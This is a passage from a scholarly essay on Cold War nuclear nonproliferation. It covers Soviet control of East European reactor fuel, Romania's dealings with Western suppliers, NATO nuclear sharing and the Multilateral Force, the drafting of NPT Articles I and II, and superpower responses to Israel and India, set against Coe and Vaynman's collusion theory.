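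Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called Moscow's refusal to supply the model bomb a "blunder" because it came too late to stop the programme and left Moscow without any leverage over it. Khrushchev's son recalled that his father had come to think that, unless relations improved, "the later the better" for China to master the technology. The retired Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev wrote that Khrushchev feared being dragged into a conflict with the West.

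Khrushchev's view of an armed ally changed before he had any joint nonproliferation policy with Washington, which is good evidence for part of Coe and Vaynman's argument. Shen and Xia's account of his motive supports the argument less. If Khrushchev gave the aid because he needed Mao's support at home, and stopped once his position was secure, he may have learned very little about armed allies in general. He never offered a bomb to his allies in the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's military alliance in Eastern Europe, even in 1957, which also suggests that his general view of armed allies changed little.

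### How the Soviet Union controlled nuclear technology in Eastern Europe

The East European programmes began with the same January 1955 announcement. Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Poland, Romania, Hungary and Bulgaria each received a research reactor of about 2 megawatts that ran on enriched uranium from the Soviet Union. The first started up in 1957.

Reactors this small are poor sources of bomb material. A reactor makes at most about one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat, so a 2-megawatt reactor running 300 days a year could make up to about 600 grams a year. The IAEA uses 8 kilograms as the approximate amount needed for a bomb. Making that much would take more than thirteen years, and considerably longer in practice because enriched fuel yields less plutonium. By the same calculation, China's 7-megawatt reactor could have produced enough in about four years.

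Power reactors needed tighter control. The Soviet Union exported the VVER, a pressurized-water reactor that has to be shut down for refueling. Operators who want good bomb material have to remove the fuel early, which on a VVER requires frequent shutdowns that are easy to notice. The Soviet Union built the RBMK, a graphite reactor that can be refueled while running, only on its own territory.

These reactors were only relatively unsuited to weapons, however. A 440-megawatt VVER, the standard export model of the 1970s, leaves roughly 100 kilograms of plutonium a year in its spent fuel. The mixture of isotopes is poor for a weapon, but a government with a reprocessing plant could still have used it, so what happened to the fuel mattered more than the design of the reactor.

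The Soviet Union made the reactor fuel for its East European customers, and no other supplier could readily replace it. After the spent fuel had cooled for a few years, it went back to the Soviet Union with its plutonium. Moscow supplied no plants for enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. An East European government that wanted a bomb would have had to keep spent fuel that Moscow expected back, build a reprocessing plant in secret, and risk losing new deliveries. It could not easily use local uranium instead, because the Soviet Union took most of the ore mined in the region.

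Czechoslovakia was a partial exception. Its first power station, which Moscow agreed in the 1950s to help build, used heavy water and natural uranium, a combination better suited to making plutonium. It operated from 1972 until an accident in 1977, and the later Czechoslovak reactors were VVERs. Soviet planners had evidently not worked out the whole system of controls by 1955. They also applied it beyond their satellites, to neutral Finland, which bought VVERs and sent its spent fuel back on similar terms.

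Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) argues that competition among suppliers helps states to get the bomb, because buyers can play one seller off against another. For years most of Eastern Europe could not do this, because its only supplier was the Soviet Union. The United States and its allies did much to protect that monopoly by restricting exports of nuclear and other strategic goods to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. They did not need to collude with Moscow to do this, since their aim was to hold back the Soviet bloc.

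In the 1960s Moscow gave its allies aircraft and missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, but Soviet units kept the warheads. Moscow did not share decisions about nuclear weapons either. In *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, Kramer (1995) finds no evidence that Soviet leaders consulted or even informed their East European allies before putting missiles in Cuba in 1962.

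### When the allies joined the treaty

All six East European allies signed the treaty on 1 July 1968, the day it opened for signature, and ratified it over the next twenty months. The table also gives the dates for three Soviet clients outside Europe.

| State | Ratified or acceded |
|---|---|
| Hungary | May 1969 |
| Poland | June 1969 |
| Czechoslovakia | July 1969 |
| Bulgaria | September 1969 |
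| East Germany | October 1969 |
| Romania | February 1970 |
| Soviet Union | March 1970 |
| Libya | May 1975 |
| Egypt | February 1981 |
| Cuba | November 2002 |

Five of the allies had ratified the treaty before West Germany signed it in November 1969. This is surprising if they joined mainly in return for their neighbours' restraint, because Poland and Czechoslovakia had more reason than most to fear a German bomb and could have waited for West Germany to commit. The Soviet Union itself waited for the West German signature before completing its ratification. The most likely explanation is that Moscow wanted its allies to join early to press West Germany to follow. The allies may have wanted the same thing, so we cannot tell from their early ratifications whether anyone had to push them.

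### Romania

Romania is the only Warsaw Pact ally known to have considered nuclear weapons. Soviet troops left the country in 1958, and in the 1960s its leaders pursued an increasingly independent foreign policy. From 1964 they negotiated with Western suppliers for nuclear technology, a history that Gheorghe reconstructed in two earlier articles. They eventually bought Canadian power reactors, which can be refuelled without shutting down and run on natural uranium, so Romania did not need Soviet enriched fuel for them. An American company supplied a research reactor.

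Romania also attacked the draft treaty in public. At the disarmament talks in Geneva, its delegates asked for firmer commitments to disarm and for a promise that nuclear powers would not use or threaten to use their weapons against states without them. Romania refused to join the other Warsaw Pact members in endorsing the draft at a meeting in Sofia in March 1968, but it still signed the treaty in July. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia came seven weeks later, so it cannot be the reason Romania signed, although it may have affected ratification.

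Joining the treaty made it easier for Romania to buy Western reactors, an advantage the bloc's other members had less use for. Western governments were more willing to sell to a country whose nuclear material was under IAEA inspection, and from 1976 Canada required its customers to join the treaty or accept equivalent safeguards. The grand bargain therefore explains at least as much of Romania's decision as Soviet pressure does. Romania's leaders still did not believe in the treaty. In 1975, as Gheorghe recounts in Gavin and colleagues, a Chinese vice-premier told his Romanian counterpart, Ilie Verdeț, that treaties were pieces of paper that could be torn up at any time. Verdeț agreed that many had "remained just blank pieces of paper".

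Romania also broke the NPT's rules while it was a member. In 1992, after the communist government had fallen, the IAEA learned that Romanian scientists had secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium in 1985. This was only an experiment, since a bomb would have required about 80,000 times as much. Still, Romania was the only ally that had escaped Soviet control of its nuclear supplies, and it was also the only one that tried to separate plutonium secretly.

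The case fits the collusion theory poorly, because the theory predicts that neither superpower will supply a state that the other is trying to restrain. The Americans and Canadians sold Romania equipment that weakened Moscow's hold over its ally, partly because they wanted to encourage a dissenter in the Soviet bloc. Safeguards made the sales less dangerous. But better East–West relations opened the Western market to Romania, so in this case cooperation between the blocs loosened the nuclear control that hostility had kept tight.

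### Soviet terms outside Europe

The Soviet Union was less consistent with clients further away. It supplied Egypt with a 2-megawatt research reactor, which started up in 1961 without IAEA safeguards. Egypt signed the NPT in 1968 but did not ratify it until 1981. By then it had ended its friendship treaty with Moscow, aligned itself with the United States and begun seeking American power reactors. If a superpower's influence brought about the ratification, it was more likely American than Soviet.

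Libya fits the pattern of conditional supply much better. It ratified the treaty in May 1975, and that year the Soviet Union agreed to build it a 10-megawatt research reactor. The timing suggests that ratification was a condition of the sale. The two governments also discussed a power station, but it was never built. Libya later pursued a secret enrichment programme with equipment from a smuggling network based in Pakistan, so the Soviet terms controlled what Moscow sold but did not end Libya's interest in a bomb. A decade after the Libyan sale, Moscow used the promise of power reactors to bring North Korea into the treaty.

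Cuba was the most dependent of these clients and the most defiant about the treaty. In November 1962, after the missile crisis, the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan refused Fidel Castro's request to keep the tactical nuclear weapons still on the island. He told Castro that Soviet law forbade such transfers, though apparently no such law existed. In June 1968 Cuba was one of only four countries to vote against the treaty in the General Assembly, and it stayed out until 2002. The Soviet Union nevertheless agreed in 1976 to build two power reactors in Cuba, and accepted IAEA safeguards that covered only that plant. This is an exception to Verdier's account, in which both superpowers insisted on comprehensive safeguards for non-members.

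Moscow therefore either could not make Castro join or did not think it worth the trouble. Cuba had no enrichment or reprocessing plant and never finished the reactors. The Soviet government could tolerate a client outside the treaty as long as the client had no way to build a bomb.

### Coerced, protected or uninterested?

In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) counts about thirty states that have considered getting nuclear weapons. More than half were on the American side, whereas the only Soviet treaty allies among them were China, North Korea and Romania. By the 1970s, five of America's fourteen NATO allies had considered the bomb, compared with one of the Warsaw Pact's seven members.

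This is only weak evidence that Moscow controlled its allies better than Washington did, because the numbers are small. If the six states that considered the bomb had been distributed at random among those twenty-one, the Warsaw Pact would have contained one or none of them about 31 per cent of the time. NATO also included richer countries with stronger nuclear industries, such as Britain, France and West Germany, which would have been more likely to consider the bomb in any alliance.

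Lanoszka's own theory, which he developed for American alliances, is that allies believe a nuclear guarantee when the protector keeps conventional forces on their territory, and become interested in the bomb when they expect those forces to leave. Soviet troops were in East Germany, Poland and Hungary throughout this period, and in Czechoslovakia from 1968, and none of the four is known to have seriously considered a bomb. Romania, which had no Soviet troops after 1958, did seriously consider one. But Bulgaria had no Soviet troops either and showed no such interest. The Romanians had also wanted the Soviet army to leave, so it is hard to say they feared abandonment.

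The larger difficulty is that the Soviet troops in Hungary protected it from NATO but had also crushed its revolution in 1956. A Hungarian leader who never asked for a bomb might have felt safe, or might have feared how Moscow would respond if he tried to get one. Lanoszka argues that once an ally has started seeking nuclear weapons, its protector can best stop it by using economic and technological power over it, because threats to withdraw protection only deepen the ally's fears. Moscow had that power over Hungary but had largely lost it over China by the time it withdrew its specialists.

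Events after 1989 help to show whether coercion alone had kept Eastern Europe from seeking the bomb. Soviet forces left Hungary and Czechoslovakia in 1991 and finished leaving Poland in 1993, but none of these countries joined NATO before 1999. For several years they had neither a Soviet garrison nor a Western security guarantee. If coercion alone had held them back, their interest in the bomb should have revived. There is no sign that it did, and their governments worked to join the West instead. They may have held back because a weapons programme would have ruined their chances of joining, and because the nuclear industry they inherited could not produce bomb material. Even so, most of the Warsaw Pact seems to have had little desire for the bomb that Moscow needed to suppress.

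This evidence gives the collusion theory mixed support. For Coe and Vaynman's theory to hold, most states must comply willingly, and most of Eastern Europe probably did. Each superpower must also bear some burden in restraining its own clients, but here the burden was small. The Soviet Union already dominated these countries for other reasons and could control their fuel with little extra effort. It would have had good reason to do so whatever the United States did, if only because a Hungarian or Polish bomb would have made the next revolt far more dangerous to put down.

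## 1957–1968: from arming allies to a joint treaty text

While Moscow kept nuclear warheads from its East European allies, the United States was preparing its allies to use them. By 1960 it had thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of which allied aircraft and missiles would have delivered in a war. In 1968 it signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that forbade giving nuclear weapons to anyone. Coe and Vaynman's theory holds only if this change happened because both superpowers had learned how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be.

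### How the United States shared nuclear weapons

The first American nuclear weapons reached Europe in September 1954, because NATO's planners believed that Soviet conventional forces could overrun the continent. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, which made it clear that Soviet rockets would soon be able to hit American cities. European governments began to doubt that Washington would risk those cities to defend them. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) describes how France and West Germany started to discuss nuclear cooperation, which pushed the United States to offer its allies more.

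At a summit in Paris that December, NATO agreed to keep stocks of American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use. American troops would guard the warheads in peacetime. In a war, the president could release them to NATO's supreme commander in Europe, who is always an American, and only then could crews arm the allied aircraft, artillery and missiles. But Leopoldo Nuti notes in Maddux and Macdonald's forum that a congressional committee that inspected American bases in Europe in 1960 found that American control over some of the weapons had become dangerously weak.

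Nuclear sharing was partly meant to stop allies from building their own bombs. Nuti accepts that sharing can count as a nonproliferation policy, but thinks it made West Europeans more interested in the bomb. The United States also tried to stop Euratom, the European atomic energy community, from building a uranium enrichment plant. Eisenhower doubted that the spread of nuclear weapons could be stopped. He said that expecting to keep American nuclear secrets was "sticking our heads in the sand".

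Britain received much more help than the other allies. It had tested its own bomb in 1952, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had already made substantial progress in developing nuclear weapons. At Nassau in December 1962, President Kennedy agreed to sell Britain Polaris missiles for its submarines, and Britain made the warheads itself.

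In September 1958 the French leader, Charles de Gaulle, proposed that the United States, Britain and France direct NATO's nuclear strategy together, and Washington refused. France tested a nuclear bomb in 1960. Kennedy first tried to persuade France to give up its weapons and later offered it missiles if it would join a NATO nuclear force, but de Gaulle was not interested. In March 1966 he demanded that NATO's headquarters and all foreign troops leave France.

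France is Coe and Vaynman's main example of an American ally that became harder to control once it had the bomb. But de Gaulle began withdrawing French forces from NATO's command in 1959, a year before the first French test, so the bomb did not start the quarrel, though it may have made leaving seem safer. Britain is also a difficult case for the theory, because its reliance on American missiles tied it more closely to Washington. The political scientist Mark Bell argues that nuclear weapons made Britain more willing to act independently of the United States, but Nuti points out that Bell's evidence comes only from the Middle East.

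### The Multilateral Force

West Germany was the ally that worried both superpowers most. It was rich and exposed to attack, though in 1954 it had promised not to make nuclear weapons on its own soil. In December 1960 the United States proposed a Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of nuclear-armed vessels that NATO members would own and crew together. American officials hoped that a share in the fleet would satisfy West Germany's wish for a say over nuclear weapons without giving it weapons of its own.

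The first plan was for five submarines. In February 1963 Kennedy switched to surface ships, and the plan grew to twenty-five ships with 200 missiles. Sailors from several countries would serve on each ship so that no single government could take it over. The United States would keep a veto on firing the missiles. The US Navy tested a mixed crew on one of its destroyers.

Few governments wanted this fleet. Selezneva (2025), in *Negotiations on Articles I & II of NPT*, calls West Germany its only strong supporter. The US Defense Department thought more missiles unnecessary and preferred to consult the allies about nuclear planning. According to the head of the navy at the time, Kennedy supported the force "only as an idea" that the allies could have if they wanted it. France opposed it because it would strengthen American leadership in NATO. Britain proposed a different fleet, the Atlantic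 Nuclear Force, in December 1964. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss joked that the British proposal had ended the original one, though neither fleet had been built.

Soviet leaders saw the plan to keep West Germany non-nuclear as a way for it to gain nuclear weapons. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, predicted in 1963 that the West Germans would first try to replace the rule of unanimity with majority voting, which would remove the American veto. This fear had some basis. The West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, said in 1964 that his country and the United States might share nuclear weapons between themselves if NATO could not agree on the force, and President Johnson warned him not to try.

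In December 1964 Johnson told his officials to stop pressing the allies to accept the plan, and leaked the instruction so that Moscow and the plan's American supporters would know about it. Some of those supporters kept lobbying. The United States did not formally drop the plan until 1966.

### Cooperation before China's test

The two governments were looking for common rules before China had a bomb. In 1958 Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, proposed that the UN General Assembly act to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet bloc abstained on a 1959 version of his resolution, and the United States abstained on another in 1960. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously approved a version calling for an agreement under which nuclear states would not give up control of their weapons and other states would not make or acquire any. The United States could support it and keep its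 warheads in Europe because American troops still controlled them.

Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, were alarmed by the spread of nuclear weapons well before China's test. In February 1963 McNamara told Kennedy that eight more countries would have nuclear weapons within ten years. A month later, Kennedy warned publicly that a president in the 1970s might face as many as twenty-five nuclear powers. That April the United States showed the Soviet Union a three-article draft of a nonproliferation treaty, with a note reserving NATO's right to create a multilateral nuclear force. The Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, rejected any such force but did not object to NATO's existing arrangements.

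In August 1963 the superpowers and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. McNamara's forecast came from a paper comparing how far nuclear weapons would spread with and without a test ban, so nonproliferation was clearly one of the American aims. But France and China refused to sign the treaty, and it did not stop signatories from building a bomb. During the negotiations Kennedy instructed his envoy, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China's programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In 1964, according to Selezneva, Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to offer concessions on the Multilateral Force in return for Soviet help against China, but he also failed.

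Elisabeth Roehrlich, a reviewer in Maddux and Macdonald's forum, asks how such early cooperation fits the collusion theory, since Coe and Vaynman date the change to the mid-1960s. One possible answer, suggested by the overtures about China, is that by 1963 the superpowers could agree on a rule for everyone but not yet on coercing a particular country.

Moscow was also closer to accepting a treaty than its public statements implied. On 2 October 1963 Khrushchev told his Warsaw Pact allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear sharing if a nonproliferation agreement kept West Germany away from nuclear weapons. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, was furious and insisted that the treaty explicitly ban multilateral forces. The East Germans wanted Moscow at least to keep denouncing the proposed Multilateral Force in public. A few weeks later the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told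 Kennedy that Moscow would sign a treaty if the United States gave up the force, which left American policy as the main obstacle.

### China's test and the Gilpatric Committee

On 14 October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Two days later China tested its first bomb. The new Soviet leaders took a harder line, partly because their allies accused Khrushchev of conceding too much. In February 1965 Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told Johnson that Moscow would treat West German access to nuclear weapons in any form as a threat to its security.

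China's test changed what American intelligence analysts expected of other countries. In 1963 they judged that India "probably would not" start a weapons programme if China tested a bomb. After the test, they put the chances that India would start one at better than even.

In November 1964 Johnson asked Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy defense secretary, to lead a committee on how to respond. At its first meeting Gilpatric noted that some officials wondered whether the spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, but the committee concluded that the United States could stop it. Its secret report of January 1965 recommended seeking a nonproliferation treaty and negotiating with Moscow on limiting strategic weapons. Johnson did not adopt all its recommendations at once, but many later became policy.

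Both sides in the argument about America's change of course use this report. Nicholas Miller emphasises its warning that China's test could lead many other states to seek the bomb. Andrew Coe, reviewing Miller's book in the roundtable by Saunders and colleagues, points instead to the committee's conclusions that the United States would lose influence over allies that acquired the bomb, and that it could prevent proliferation only with Soviet help. These are the two main parts of the collusion theory, which the committee set out three years before the treaty. But since the report contains both the warning and these conclusions, we cannot tell from it which mattered more to Johnson.

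### The argument over Articles I and II

The negotiations depended on how the treaty would describe the forbidden transfer. Each superpower wanted the text to restrain the other's alliance without disturbing its own.

| Text | What a nuclear state could not do | Effect on NATO |
|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Put weapons under a non-nuclear state's national control, or increase the number of states and organisations able to use them independently | Allowed the Multilateral Force |
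| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Give non-nuclear states or their troops any part in the ownership, control or use of weapons, even under an alliance's command | Ended the Multilateral Force and threatened existing nuclear sharing |
| Working group's text, September 1966 | Transfer weapons or control over them to a non-nuclear state, alone or jointly with its allies | Ended the Multilateral Force |
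| Final text | Transfer weapons or control over them to "any recipient whatsoever" | Ended the Multilateral Force, with no mention of alliances |

The American draft had a large loophole. It would have let West Germany gain a share in a nuclear force that Washington could not veto, as long as the number of independent nuclear forces did not rise above the 1965 total of five. France, for example, could have handed its weapons to a joint European force that West Germany and others controlled by majority vote. This force would have replaced France's own, so the total would have stayed at five. The Soviet delegation complained that a whole fleet of nuclear missiles could pass through the loophole.

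The Soviet draft, by contrast, was too strict for the United States because it would have stopped West German pilots from using American bombs even in wartime and under NATO command. George Bunn, an American negotiator, told Soviet diplomats that NATO's consultations and two-key arrangements were "sacrosanct". Under the two-key arrangements, an ally and the United States both had to act before a weapon could be used.

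Meanwhile McNamara was preparing a substitute for the Multilateral Force. In 1965 he proposed a committee in which allied defence ministers would discuss nuclear plans. *A nuclear education*, a history of the resulting Nuclear Planning Group, traces it to the discovery that much of the tension within NATO arose because the allies knew so little about American weapons and their intended uses. The committee gave West Germany a voice in nuclear planning but no share in owning or controlling the weapons. Moscow protested against the committee too, and American officials could not tell whether its objections were genuine or an attempt to divide NATO.

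In early 1966 the Soviet delegation in Geneva called the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet, the principal obstacle to a treaty, and said it could sign a text that prohibited transfers to a multilateral group within an alliance. Bunn and his colleagues took this as a hint that Moscow would tolerate NATO's other arrangements. At about the same time, Senate hearings indicated that Congress would not change the law to let the force own American warheads. By then Washington was offering to give up a force that few allies wanted and that Congress would probably have blocked.

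Rusk and Gromyko made progress in New York in September 1966 and left three diplomats from each side to draft the wording. The six men soon agreed on a text that mentioned military alliances. American officials responsible for Germany would not accept it, and the chief American negotiator, William Foster, warned that the United States would not sign a treaty that prohibited nuclear sharing. Gromyko gave way and proposed the phrase "any recipient whatsoever", which the group had already considered. The phrase prevented the United States from giving nuclear weapons to a jointly owned fleet, to NATO or even to Britain, but it did not mention alliances or consultation between allies.

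The two governments had settled the main wording by the end of 1966, but did not present it in Geneva until 24 August 1967, when they submitted separate but identical drafts. In the meantime, Washington had to persuade its allies to accept the wording. In February 1967 the West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, publicly accused the superpowers of "atomic complicity". *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), an American briefing paper from that April, reports that the West Germans were reluctant to renounce nuclear weapons forever while Moscow still blocked German reunification, but preferred not to state this objection.

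### What NATO kept

The United States gave its allies a written interpretation of the treaty as a set of questions and answers. On this reading, the treaty covered only what it expressly prohibited, so NATO could keep discussing nuclear plans and American warheads could stay in Europe under American guard. Washington also assured its allies that a future European federation could inherit the nuclear status of one of its members, as *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence* explains. The members would first have to merge into one state, which was much less likely than a shared fleet.

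That left open who would control the warheads in a war, when the United States planned to hand some of them to allied crews. According to the Nautilus Institute's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's Gordian Knot*, the American answer was that the treaty would not apply in wartime.

Historians disagree about whether Moscow accepted this interpretation. Alberque, who worked at NATO when he wrote his study, argues that the two governments deliberately wrote the treaty to fit NATO's arrangements. Selezneva calls the result an "agreement to disagree". When the Americans shared their interpretation with Moscow, Soviet diplomats replied that one-sided interpretations would not bind them. In 1968 the US deputy secretary of defense, Paul Nitze, told the Senate that the treaty would not interfere with existing arrangements, and the Soviet government still went ahead with the treaty. Russia did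 not start calling nuclear sharing a violation until 2014. Moscow probably understood what the Americans intended and decided that a legal commitment from West Germany mattered more than disputing their interpretation.

The Soviet Union may also have wanted to remain free to prepare its allies to use nuclear weapons. Pacific Forum (2025) cites research by Jarosław Pałka on the Vistula programme, a plan to supply the Polish army with Soviet nuclear weapons in wartime. Moscow and Warsaw agreed on it in 1967, during the treaty negotiations. Like the American arrangements, it left the warheads with the superpower in peacetime. A strict ban on such preparations would have been awkward for both Moscow and Washington.

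In several respects, this was collusion in Coe and Vaynman's sense. A few American and Soviet diplomats agreed on the central articles in private, and West Germany bore most of the burden. But the Americans defended West German interests and refused to accept wording that might have ended NATO's nuclear sharing.

### What other states changed

Other governments failed to change Articles I and II after August 1967, but they changed much of the rest. The first joint drafts left the article on safeguards blank. West Germany, Italy and their partners wanted Euratom to keep its own inspectors, and the final text allows states to negotiate safeguards with the IAEA as a group. The superpowers had also proposed a treaty of unlimited duration. Italy and West Germany objected, and the compromise was a 25-year term.

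Mexico had more influence on the disarmament clause than any other country. Burr (2018), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments*, traces the clause to a fear among non-nuclear states that the treaty would give them permanent second-class status. Mexico proposed a duty to negotiate on a list of specific goals, including an end to all nuclear tests and the elimination of existing stockpiles. The superpowers accepted the duty but left out the list. They also accepted a Mexican proposal on sharing peaceful nuclear technology, because they wanted non-nuclear states to support the treaty. Sweden then persuaded them to mention nuclear disarmament explicitly and to allow for a review conference every five years.

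A declassified State Department history also records proposals in early 1968 from Brazil, Britain, Romania, Nigeria, Spain and Egypt, followed by American–Soviet talks about which changes to make. Other states could bargain, but the two superpowers decided together what went into the joint draft. They turned down Romania's request for a promise not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states. Instead, they and Britain promised to seek immediate Security Council action if anyone attacked or threatened such a state with nuclear weapons. India was unimpressed, and Hunt quotes an Indian journalist who thought the treaty would divide the world into nuclear powers, the allies they protected, and countries with no real guarantee.

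These concessions count against the view that the nuclear powers simply imposed the treaty. If they could have dictated its terms, they would have had no reason to let Mexico rewrite some of them. But most of the changes required little from the superpowers, since a duty to negotiate with no deadline did not oblige them to give up any weapons. The 25-year term was probably the largest concession, because it gave the other members a chance to decide the treaty's future in 1995.

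### Why the superpowers changed course

Coe and Miller disagree about whether France or China changed American policy. Miller thinks China's test convinced Washington that it could no longer let selected allies have the bomb. If each new nuclear power encouraged several more states to follow, helping even a few allies could spread the bomb to many countries. He thinks the British and French tests caused less alarm because both countries were industrial powers whose main enemy already had the bomb, whereas China was poor and several of its rivals had no nuclear weapons.

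Coe replies that the change started before China's test. From 1961, after France's test, the Kennedy administration discouraged allies from acquiring nuclear weapons and tried to persuade France to give up its own. The administration fitted electronic locks to American weapons in Europe and added an American veto to the plan for the Multilateral Force. It also created an arms control agency, supported the Irish resolution and negotiated the test ban. Coe admits that Kennedy later weakened or reversed some of these measures, but sees them as the start of the new policy.

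Miller answers that they reflected Kennedy's personal convictions and his worries about West Germany and China, and that France did not cause them. Kennedy still offered France missiles, and neither he nor Johnson had fully given up the Multilateral Force when China tested a nuclear weapon. Miller adds that Coe and Vaynman themselves say that discussions after China's test persuaded Washington to drop the force.

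Coe is right about the timing, since McNamara and Kennedy were predicting a rapid spread of nuclear weapons more than a year before China's test. Another reviewer, Matthew Fuhrmann, found the same fear in a CIA memorandum from May 1957, which called it "almost certain" that West Germany would follow if France began making weapons on its own. China's test seems to have strengthened an existing fear and given it more influence over policy. But the timing does not show that France's behaviour prompted Kennedy's measures. The Berlin and Cuba crises happened in the same years, and either could have made him want tighter control over nuclear weapons.

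Coe also doubts that the danger of a chain reaction was ever as great as Miller's explanation requires. Even after several more countries had built the bomb, the United States stopped most others, so it might have been able to arm a few allies and restrain everyone else. Coe thinks it could not do this because the Soviet Union would have armed its own allies in response. Kennedy worried, for example, that Israel's reactor might lead Egypt to ask Moscow for nuclear weapons. This is still a chain reaction, but through the rival superpower, so Coe's and Miller's explanations are closer than their disagreement makes them seem.

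Coe himself raises another possibility, that American leaders changed policy because they came to believe proliferation could be stopped. If Eisenhower thought it inevitable, helping allies was a way of making the best of it. The Gilpatric Committee removed that argument for helping them when it decided that the United States could prevent proliferation. China's test also showed that a country with modest industry could build a bomb, so controls aimed at a few rich states were no longer enough.

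Nuti thinks that both Coe and Miller give too much weight to proliferation itself. When the Soviet Union could barely reach American territory, the United States could give its allies some control over nuclear weapons at little risk. Once Soviet missiles could destroy American cities, an ally that started a war could provoke an attack on them. Nuti attributes the change to the Soviet Union nearing strategic parity, meaning a nuclear force roughly equal to America's. Parity came too late to explain Kennedy's measures, because the United States still had far more long-range missiles in 1962 and kept a clear lead for several more years. But Nuti's argument depends only on the United States being vulnerable to Soviet attack, which it was by 1962.

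Nuti's explanation of Soviet policy, that Moscow's main concern was always Germany, is stronger. He quotes a Soviet diplomat at the UN, from research by Balazs Szalontai, who called the treaty "directed against the FRG", meaning West Germany. Soviet conduct in the negotiations, from Khrushchev's offer in 1963 to Gromyko's concession in 1966, fits this explanation well. The Soviet quarrel with China helps explain why Moscow stopped trusting its allies with the bomb, but the treaty could not undo China's test, while it could still stop a West German bomb. Moscow had feared West Germany for years, however, so that fear cannot explain why agreement came only in 1966. The timing depended more on Washington's decision to abandon the Multilateral Force.

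The two governments therefore seem to have reached the same treaty for different reasons. American leaders feared a general spread of nuclear weapons, while Soviet leaders wanted above all to bind one country. Coe and Vaynman's theory can allow for different motives, but it requires both superpowers to help stop other states from getting nuclear weapons. The same Soviet diplomat said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb "would not cause any serious international tension". If his government agreed with him, it had little reason to make sacrifices to stop one.

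## 1968–1979: pressure on states that stayed out

When the treaty entered into force in March 1970, Israel, India and South Africa had not signed it, and each had, or would soon have, a nuclear plant that IAEA inspectors could not enter. South Korea had signed but not ratified it. Taiwan had ratified it, but was acquiring facilities that could supply plutonium for a bomb. To judge whether the superpowers colluded against these five, we need to know who pressed each government to stop, what they threatened to take away, what the other superpower did, and how the government responded.

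### Israel and the understanding of 1969

Israel had built a reactor at Dimona with French help, and by 1968 American officials suspected that it was close to having a bomb. The United States had leverage because Israel wanted to buy fifty Phantom fighter-bombers. That November a Pentagon official, Paul Warnke, tried to get a firm commitment against nuclear weapons in return for the aircraft. Yitzhak Rabin, then Israel's ambassador, repeated that his country would not be the first to "introduce" nuclear weapons to the Middle East. When Warnke asked what this meant, Rabin indicated that a weapon nobody had tested or announced did not count as introduced. President Johnson let the sale go ahead without the commitment Warnke had sought.

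In 1969 some of President Nixon's officials wanted to hold back the aircraft until Israel promised more, but Nixon refused. On 26 September he met the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, in private. Neither published an account of the conversation, so historians have had to reconstruct the understanding they reached from what followed. American visits to Dimona ended, Washington stopped pressing Israel to sign the treaty, and Israel neither declared its weapons nor openly tested one.

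In Maddux and Macdonald's forum, Hal Brands suggests that American pressure may have kept nuclear weapons from appearing openly in the Middle East. That had some value, because Egypt would have found it much harder to stay non-nuclear if Israel had openly declared its bomb. But under Coe and Vaynman's theory, a superpower will bear some burden to restrain its clients, and in Israel's case the United States gave up its best source of leverage without using it.

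The Soviet Union behaved more as the theory predicts. Egypt reportedly asked it for nuclear weapons in the mid-1960s, and Moscow refused. Egypt then declined to ratify the treaty while Israel stayed outside it, so American leniency towards Israel helped keep Egypt out for more than a decade.

### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied and that used American heavy water. A month later Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too. The minister asked how to stop nuclear technology from spreading further, and Kissinger apparently had no answer. The conversation appears in the National Security Archive's collection of American records, *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role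 in the 1974 Initiative* (2014).

Canada suspended its nuclear aid to India within days of the 1974 test, but neither superpower did anything comparable. Kissinger decided against a public rebuke, reasoning that it could not undo the test, and the United States went on supplying fuel for India's power station at Tarapur. The Soviet Union, which had signed a friendship treaty with India in 1971, did not criticise the test. In 1976 it agreed to sell India heavy water for a power reactor that Canada had stopped helping to build, but it insisted on IAEA safeguards, which India resisted until late 1977.

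India therefore does not fit the picture of a superpower protecting its client from the other's pressure, since Washington applied very little. Both superpowers failed to stop India from getting the bomb. They had some excuse, because American intelligence had failed to predict the test, and taking a bomb away from a country is harder than stopping it from building one. The theory has more trouble explaining why Moscow supplied heavy water that another supplier had withheld as a punishment, even though Moscow required the inspections that Canada had neglected.

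### The Nuclear Suppliers Group

American officials had started to worry about nuclear exports before the Indian test. The NPT requires safeguards on exported nuclear material and equipment, but does not mention technology such as plant designs. Some of its members, meeting as the Zangger Committee, had drawn up a "trigger list" of exports that required safeguards. Buyers of listed items had to accept IAEA safeguards, promise not to use the items for explosives and impose the same conditions on any re-export, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Why was the NSG created?* explains. But the list did not cover enrichment and reprocessing technology, and France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee. In March 1974 an interagency committee in Washington proposed talks among the suppliers, and the proposal became urgent after the Indian test two months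 later.

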